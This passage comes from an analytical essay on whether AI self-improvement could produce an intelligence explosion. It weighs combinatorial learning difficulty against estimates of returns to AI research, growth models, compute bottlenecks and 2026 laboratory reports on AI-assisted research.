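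Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, bases his reply to Naam on hardware. He agrees that an AI won't improve itself beyond comprehension within days or weeks, and gives the time needed for testing as another reason. Suppose an AI runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to try, each needing ten hours of training and two of testing. Trying them one after another would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, and the AI is too large to run many copies at once.

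But if computing power doubles every eighteen months, as it long did, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Hertling therefore expects that within two decades a single AI would become a civilisation of copies. His two points partly conflict, because the same hardware gains would also speed up testing. After ten years, the original 10,000 computers could run 100 tests at once and finish a round in five days. This would require chips to keep improving, but it wouldn't require anyone to learn faster.

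### A chess program as the model of a designer

Edward Felten's argument for Princeton CITP uses the history of chess programs and doesn't involve quadratic difficulty. He shows that the programs' Elo ratings rose nearly linearly for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. He then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after time T it would be roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

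Felten finds it very plausible that machine design is like this, but says that nobody can know. He concludes that Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable and that those who expect one bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable to conclude from an analogy, but it is a weaker claim than the sceptic's fifth premise.

Felten's equation also describes the case in which learning n concepts takes 2^n units of work. If R is the work done so far, then n is the logarithm of R, and a learner whose speed is proportional to n adds to R at a rate proportional to log R. The blog post *Takeoff Speed* uses the same equation in its most pessimistic example, but there R is accumulated research and intelligence is log R. After a million steps, the system's intelligence is still below 17. By Felten's definition, where intelligence is R itself, it would be about 15 million.

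The choice of scale also affects Felten's chess evidence. A program's Elo rating grows with the logarithm of computing power, but its odds of winning grow as computing power to the power 0.6. If the speed of designing machines were proportional to the odds rather than the rating, intelligence would grow as time to the power 2.5. Starting from about 1, it would reach about 3 million after a thousand units of time, compared with about 8,000 under Felten's assumption. Neither is an explosion. The chess data fit both assumptions equally well, so they can't show whether research output depends on a system's rating or its odds.

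### Which returns count as normal

*Takeoff Speed* also considers milder diminishing returns than the logarithm. If intelligence is proportional to the square root of accumulated research, it grows linearly with time. If the exponent is 2/3 instead of 1/2, it grows roughly as the square of time. Growth is exponential only if intelligence is directly proportional to research, and with any exponent above one, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. This exponent is the same quantity as m/k. The post concludes that an exponential intelligence explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns at all, which its author thinks is unlikely.

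In a comment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects to treating direct proportionality, where doubling the research doubles the result, as the case without diminishing returns. He considers it nearly as natural to expect a fixed amount of extra research to double efficiency, because clever tricks more often improve efficiency by 10 percent than by a fixed number of units. He cites semiconductors, whose output has grown much faster than the research behind it, which implies that output scales with research raised to a power above one.

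This is compatible with the finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts on the best chips doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times in that period. If maintaining this pace took eighteen times as much research, research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed more researchers than the last, but each doubling of research effort still went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Sceptics cite the growing number of researchers needed, while optimists cite the number of transistor doublings per doubling of effort. The optimists' measure is the relevant one for the loop, provided that it describes how fast AI could do research and not just how many transistors fit on a chip.

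Christiano's point about tricks is about m, and it could overturn the sceptic's result. Suppose learning n tricks and all their six-way relations takes n^6 units of work, and each trick makes the system 10 percent faster. Speed then grows exponentially while the work grows only polynomially, so learning must eventually speed up. But it first gets slower until about the fifty-third trick, which takes nearly 300,000 times as long as the second. The system doesn't return to its starting rate of learning until it has about 270 tricks. If the useful tricks ran out before then, an observer would see only that learning had slowed down.

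His other objection is that the post assumes a fixed amount of physical capital. In many economic models, output depends on both capital and technology, and some of the output goes into making more capital. He writes that in these models, even very weak returns to research lead to blow-up.

To see why, suppose machines do all the work and spend half of it building more machines and half on research. Let R be the research done so far and R^ε each machine's productivity, where ε is small and positive. Machines and research then grow at the same rate, so the number of machines becomes roughly proportional to R. Total work, the number of machines times their productivity, is therefore roughly proportional to R × R^ε = R^(1+ε). The exponent is above one however small ε is, so each doubling of R takes less time than the last.

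In the sceptic's terms, ε is m/k, which is 1/6 if relations are of order six, there are no partial clues and m is 1. On fixed hardware, each doubling of n would then take 32 times as long as the one before. If the machines can reproduce themselves, and their number takes a year to double the first time, the formula gives infinite growth after about nine years.

Real growth would stop long before that, because machines need energy and materials. Christiano expects a growth spurt of this kind to take years instead of weeks and to last until natural resources run short. The value of k matters again here, because it determines how much the system can learn before then. If resources allowed a million times as many machines, and research also grew a millionfold, the number of concepts would grow a thousandfold with k equal to 2, but only tenfold with k equal to 6. If the cost were 2^n, the system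 would learn only twenty more concepts. With a combinatorial cost, the number of machines can therefore explode while the number of concepts they learn grows very little.

### Which replies apply to learning

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* is the fullest reply to Naam, but it responds to an argument about solving problems. Roughly, as Gwern reconstructs it, the problems an intelligent agent has to solve become enormously harder as they grow, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones. Solving these brings only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences. Gwern rejects nearly every step. Since the sceptic's third premise is about the difficulty of learning, we need to check whether each objection also applies to learning.

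Gwern points out that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. In Naam's own field, chemists also use approximations instead of the exact physics.

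For learning relations, these escapes work only if partial knowledge is useful. In a low-rank table of relations, approximate numbers for each concept give approximately correct answers. In a sparse parity with six secret inputs, knowing five of them predicts the output no better than knowing none. The average case is also as hard as the worst case, because renaming the inputs turns any secret group into any other. A defender of the third premise can therefore accept everything Gwern says about routes and still maintain that neither escape works for some relations.

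Constant factors affect both learning and solving, so two learners facing the same exponent can still differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better hardware or code. If a system's speed is proportional to the number of concepts it knows, then over a long period a thousandfold speed-up lets it master about a thousand times as many concepts if k is 2, about four times as many if k is 6, and only about ten more concepts if difficulty grows as 2^n. With the same speed-up, the system that took 999 years to reach a million concepts by linear growth would take about one year, so even linear growth can be very fast.

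Extra resources can also be used for learning, as the calculation with self-reproducing machines shows. Gwern makes a similar point about Naam's spreadsheet: smaller gains from a fixed amount of computing can equally be described as each doubling needing more computing than the last, and an AI might be able to buy more.

By contrast, the objection about rewards leaves the cost of learning unchanged. Small advantages can be decisive in competition. Gwern calculates that a 2016 chess program rated 3358 would be expected to score 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, and would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Gwern also suggests that returns to neurons diminish. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion, and behaviour doesn't seem to improve in proportion, yet humans have transformed the planet. These are good reasons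 to take a modestly superhuman AI seriously, but they don't show that it would find the next improvement any sooner, unless it spends what it wins on research.

Gwern's remarks about compounding are more relevant to the loop. Scientific output may depend on several qualities multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If a system improves by 10 percent in each of four such qualities, its output rises by 46 percent. That would raise m in the formula, because each gain in knowledge would speed up research through several qualities at once. If all four qualities improved in proportion to the number of concepts known, m would be 4, which is enough for blow-up with relations among pairs or triples. This is only a possibility, and Gwern gives no measurement for AI research.

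### Combinations as a source of growth

Economists have long treated the huge number of possible combinations as an opportunity. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to make new ones. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, each attempt in his model joins two existing ideas and produces a new one if the inventors do enough research and get lucky.

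Suppose one in every hundred pairs of ideas yields a new idea. Two hundred ideas form 19,900 pairs, which yield 199 new ideas. The 399 ideas now form 59,501 untested pairs, which yield another 595. After a third round there are 5,135 ideas, and after a fourth about 132,000. But if inventors can test only 20,000 pairs a year, the first round takes a year, the second takes three, the third takes about 21 and the fourth over 600. They find about 200 new ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman therefore concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process ideas, and that there will be plenty of ideas to process.

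The sceptic and Weitzman count the same pairs, but the sceptic assumes that a mind has to learn every relation before it can move on, so each extra pair adds work. Weitzman assumes that inventors can leave most pairs untested, so an extra pair does no harm and might be useful. AI research seems closer to Weitzman's picture, because researchers are looking for a few combinations of techniques that work well and don't need to learn what all the others do. If testing capacity grows in proportion to the number of ideas, the number of ideas grows exponentially, even though the number of untested pairs grows much faster.

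A huge number of possible combinations of ideas is less useful if nearly all of them are bad. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recalls that when Paul Romer presented calculations of such numbers, his fellow economist George Akerlof is said to have asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Jones models ideas as recipes. Each recipe either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

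He assumes that the distribution has a thin tail, meaning that excellent recipes are extremely rare. In the exponential distribution, for example, the share of recipes above a given quality falls by the same factor with every extra unit of quality. The best of K recipes then has a quality roughly proportional to log K. Returns diminish severely, since finding a recipe twice as good means squaring the number of recipes tested. But doubling the number of ingredients also squares the number of recipes, from about a thousand with ten ingredients to about a million with twenty. The two effects cancel out, so the quality of the best recipe is proportional to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does productivity.

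The result depends on how thin the tail is, as Jones shows for several distributions.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Effect of doubling the ingredients | Productivity if ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | Adds a fixed amount to the best recipe | Grows linearly |
| Normal | Makes the best recipe 1.4 times as good | Grows at half the rate of ingredients |
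| Exponential | Makes the best recipe twice as good | Grows at the same rate as ingredients |
| Lognormal (thicker tail) | Multiplies quality by a factor that keeps rising | Grows ever faster |

Jones also offers evidence that growth works this way. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, the tail is thick, so each valuable idea is a large improvement and a constant flow of them can sustain exponential growth. With a thin tail, improvements are small, so the flow has to increase exponentially. Consistent with a thin tail, patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially. Jones cites research showing that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from half in the 1800s to over three quarters in recent decades. Counts of patents and papers partly reflect changes in law and careers, so they are only moderate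 support.

The model supports the optimist's case less than it seems to, because it assumes that evaluation takes little work. When researchers add an ingredient to the cookbook, they learn the quality of every recipe that contains it, even though each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. If they had to test recipes one at a time, even an exponentially growing number of researchers would produce only linear growth in productivity. If AI systems did the testing at a speed proportional to the quality of the best recipe so far, the number of tested recipes, K, would grow at a rate proportional to log K, which is Felten's equation again.

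Jones draws each recipe's quality independently, so trying chicken ice cream reveals nothing about beef ice cream. This makes learning harder for anyone who has to test recipes individually. A cook, however, can reject both without tasting them. If similar recipes have similar qualities, researchers can evaluate many combinations by testing a few, much as a learner can work out most of a low-rank table from a few of its cells. The sceptic's third premise raises the question of whether learning about an added ingredient takes 2^N tests or only a handful.

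In Jones's model, growth also depends on researchers, who add ingredients at a rate proportional to S^λ × N^φ, where S is the number of researchers and N is the number of ingredients. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder, and Jones assumes it is less than one. In the long run, productivity grows at λ/(β(1 − φ)) times the growth rate of the number of researchers, where β measures how thin the tail is and equals 1 for the exponential distribution and 2 for the normal. With λ equal to 1, φ equal to 0 and a normal distribution, the multiplier is one half, so a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year raises productivity by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls towards zero.

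If the people are replaced with AI systems whose research capacity is proportional to productivity, ingredients grow at a rate proportional to N^(λ/β + φ). Growth is exponential if that exponent is one, which happens when Jones's multiplier is one, and blows up if they are greater. The multiplier is r for this model, with λ/β in the role of m and 1 − φ in the role of k. With the values above, the multiplier is one half and growth would be polynomial. If past discoveries helped enough to make φ one half, the multiplier would be one, and the AI systems could sustain exponential growth without any increase in human researchers. The number of possible recipes, 2^N, doesn't appear in the multiplier.

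## Measuring the returns to AI research

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on the ratio m/k, which researchers can estimate without counting relations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI becomes when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky begins with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because this figure was more than one, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. If it had been below one, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky then describes what an AI's returns would look like if the equivalent figure were below one, slightly above one or far above one.

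His argument for a figure below one is close to the sceptic's. Most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy discoveries soon run out, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log w. With 1,000 units, it gains about 6.908. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and reinvests the total, it gains 6.915, and after that the gain hardly changes however often it reinvests.

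Yudkowsky doesn't endorse this argument. He points out that human evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that the comparison is grossly oversimplified. More usefully, he proposes that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. Estimates of r, the return to research, are an attempt to do this for AI software.

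### How to calculate r

Since r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, it can be calculated from the growth in each. If cumulative research in a field grows tenfold and the software becomes 5 times as efficient, r is log 5/log 10, or about 0.7. If the software becomes 32 times as efficient instead, r is about 1.5.

People often misestimate r by comparing efficiency with the current number of researchers instead of with cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. Suppose a laboratory has employed 100 researchers for ten years and then hires another 100. A year later, its total has risen from 1,000 to 1,200 researcher-years, or by 20 percent. If r is 1, efficiency should also have risen by 20 percent. Someone who compared that gain with the doubling of staff would put r at about 0.26. The two methods agree only if staff numbers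 have grown at a steady rate for years, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as staff. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff.

More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, though it doesn't add human ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with computers that can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half with each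 doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, and twice as many AIs are available to do it, so the doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers and that the first doubling takes 30 days.

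| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 24 days |
| Third | 54 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 12 days |
| Total | 296 days | 100 days |

If r is 1.5, all doublings after the fifth, however many, would fit into the next 46 days. Real software would approach physical limits first, and r would fall towards zero. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still grows 32-fold in the first ten months and about fourfold in the second year. An r of 0.7 would therefore rule out an accelerating loop but still allow dramatic growth in the first year.

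This measure includes every source of difficulty. An r of 0.7 might mean that relations are combinatorially hard to learn, that computers are scarce, or that the field has few good ideas left, so a low value would be consistent with the sceptic's argument but wouldn't confirm it. A value well above one would show that combinatorial difficulty, however great, is not enough to stop the loop.

### Efficiency gains set against research effort

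Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how fast AI software has improved. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to run image recognition at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In an informal analysis, the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running models.

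To get r, they also needed a measure of research effort. Epoch AI had used the number of researchers in a field and had made estimates for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

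The figure for image recognition could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. It also describes training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a set of computers can run depends on how efficiently trained models run.

The highest estimate is for a textbook combinatorial problem. A logical formula with n variables has 2^n possible sets of values, yet methods for searching them improved quickly relative to the research effort. This shows that the size of a search space is a poor guide to the returns on research. It doesn't refute the sceptic, because a problem can have a huge number of possible solutions even when better methods for solving it are easy to find.

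Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates. They thought r might be up to twice as high if they counted fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools, since these gains multiply with those from better training. It might double again if they counted new capabilities as well as efficiency. Their best guess for current research was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a feedback loop on fixed hardware, because past researchers had increasingly powerful computers to experiment on, and some of their discoveries may have been easy ones that each increase in computing power made possible.

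These adjustments are informed guesses, and they affect the answer more than the data do. Applying both increases in full would raise the 1.4 for image recognition to 5.6. The final range, 0.5 to 2, also runs from half the threshold of one to twice the threshold. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is at least decently likely, and that nobody can be confident either way.

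### Whether extra researchers help without extra computers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect of fixed hardware directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how far companies switch from one to the other when relative prices change. If wages double relative to the price of compute, companies with an elasticity of 2.58 use about six times as much compute per researcher, while companies with an elasticity of zero don't change the mix.

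The elasticity matters because AI could multiply research labour much faster than anyone can build computers. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Research effort then grows about 330-fold under Whitfill and Wu's formula if the elasticity is 2.58. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however much labour grows.

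Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can readily substitute for compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help at all without more experiments.

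Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Better algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the largest model and of the research budget by the same factor. Learning from smaller experiments increases the number only once. If runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but the number then stops growing unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating.

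Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one, an explosion on fixed hardware requires improvements to make further improvements so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. They find this implausible, so the second specification would strongly support the sceptic if the data were stronger. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect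 the elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong.

Experiments near the frontier matter particularly to the sceptic because design choices might affect the result only in combination and only at full scale. If so, researchers couldn't find the right combinations by thinking harder or running small tests, and labour and large experiments would have to grow together, as in the second specification. But they would also have to grow together if each choice worked independently and needed a large run to confirm it.

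### How long one round of improvement takes

Calculations with r usually assume that improvement is continuous, as if a better algorithm immediately sped up all later research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers what changes if each round of improvement takes time. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in an equation where ability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. On fixed hardware, with AI doing all the research, Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to an exponent of 2 − 1/r. A return of 0.7 therefore becomes 0.57 in Ord's notation, and 1.5 becomes 1.33. The two quantities are easy to mix up because the threshold is one in both.

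Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current ability. The first six levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If ability grew continuously at that rate, it would become infinite in the time of one generation. If it instead grows in steps, with each generation taking six months, it reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years. It never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount.

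Ability can become infinite only if the generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so ability can become infinite in that time even if each generation adds only a fixed amount. The generations would not shorten quickly enough if they lasted 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the sum of those lengths has no limit.

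Eth and Davidson argue that long training runs would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for building larger models. This works until training reaches some minimum duration, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. After that point, he expects growth to become a fast exponential if each generation improves ability by a fixed percentage, and later to level off.

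Many growth curves are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. If ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year, which would still be an intelligence explosion. Ord's argument makes infinite growth less plausible, but it is little reassurance about speed. He points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

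The growth of power in Fermi's reactor also depended on generation time. The power took two minutes to double because the chain reaction relied on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to fewer than one new neutron. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron, the power would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, we can't use an estimate of r to work out how much warning people would have unless we also know the generation time.

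### What laboratories reported in 2026

Much of the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short code snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.

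In another self-report, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind those percentages.

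OpenAI has reported similarly steep increases. It said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher spending almost nothing on AI in February and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

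Most of these figures describe what goes into research, such as code, money and AI labour. A laboratory could report the same figures whether its r was 0.3 or 3. Calculating r also requires a measure of how much the software improved as a result, and there is much less evidence on that.

One measure of the returns to AI research is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, though its range of uncertainty includes almost no change in pace. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam judged that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. Even if he is right, a few months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish a low return from a delayed one. Researchers may need time to learn how to use new models, and an improvement made in August may first appear in a model released the following year.

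The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, gives a clearer view of the work behind each gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model for a separate estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for every 1 percent of speed-up, although METR stresses how uncertain this is. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time.

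METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026. People would charge about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement, so $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4 percent. AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The average of 16 hours can't be used to calculate r because it doesn't show whether later improvements took more work than earlier ones.

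*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly gather the low-hanging fruit but be unable to reach the rest. If the agent is limited in the same way, a laboratory that measured only its first week of work would greatly overestimate its long-run returns.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

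Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities: the return r, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above one, progress accelerates.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep the pace rising, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

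Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff really are four times as productive, each point has added about 9 percent, which is below the threshold; they would have had to become roughly twelve times as productive to reach it. The true figure is probably lower than 9 percent, because people tend to overestimate their gains and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but has been getting stronger.

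This conclusion depends on r being 1, which they get by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The other estimates of efficiency growth they list give very different values of r if effort still triples.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
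| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

If r were 2, the threshold would be about 8 percent per point, which the staff's estimate already exceeds. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be about a third. Sceptics and optimists can therefore both cite a published estimate that supports their view.

Research effort is also hard to measure now that AI supplies some of it. Suppose AI inference makes up 10 percent of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples. Total effort then grows by a factor of about 4.3 instead of 3. If efficiency still triples, r appears to fall from 1 to about 0.76. The fall might be real, or the extra effort might not have had time to produce results. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r only when both rates are steady,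 and Cunningham and colleagues leave measurement under changing growth rates to future work.

In a July note on the paper, researchers at METR (2026) who worked on it say that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They discuss possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a reason to be cautious about inferring self-sustaining feedback, or its absence, from the pace of progress. Like Yudkowsky's reactor, its model has a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. That number can pass one before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while it is still below one.

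### What a combinatorial bottleneck would do to r

Combinatorial difficulty could make the return low from the start or make it fall as AI systems become more capable. The growth formula implies that r stays at m/k if relations involve a fixed number of concepts, and keeps falling if a system has to learn every group of concepts separately. The table compares the two patterns. Its last column assumes that a system starts with ten concepts and that its efficiency is proportional to the number it has learned.

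| Cumulative research | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 0.7 | Efficiency if every group must be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 126 | 2.0 |

The last column does not fit the historical record. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If every group had to be learned, a 700-fold gain would require going from ten concepts to 7,000, and the amount of research would have to double 6,990 times. The column could fit the record only if each new concept multiplied efficiency instead of adding to it, which would also strengthen the loop.

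The milder version is harder to rule out. If m is 1, relations of order six that gave no partial clues would make r about 0.17, lower than any of the estimates above. But nobody has measured m separately, so combinatorial difficulty could be lowering all of these estimates while the extra speed that knowledge brings partly or wholly offsets it. The difficulty could therefore be real without limiting an intelligence explosion.

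The sceptic needs a measurement of r at one laboratory as its models become more capable, and none of these studies provides one. The closest evidence is that algorithmic efficiency has grown fairly steadily while research effort grew steadily, which would not have happened if r had been falling fast. But that evidence comes mostly from before AI did much of the research. For models since 2024, outsiders have only uncertain estimates of training compute, so a recent fall in r could easily have gone unnoticed.

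Even if someone found that r was falling, they would still have to rule out simpler causes. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part takes 50 units of compute. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. A second tenfold improvement to the same part lowers the total only to 50.5. Returns fall sharply, even though the improvements didn't involve combining concepts. Returns also fall when a part nears its natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

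Laboratories could separate these causes by recording how many changes each improvement required. If the obstacle is combinatorial, changes that help by themselves should become rare, and most remaining gains should come from combinations of changes that do nothing separately. The NanoGPT record doesn't show this pattern so far. Its 82 steps average a little over 4 percent each, and each was large enough to notice, so participants could build on one another's partial progress. But the record includes only improvements that people found. The contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and some of those ideas may have failed only because they needed another change that nobody tried.
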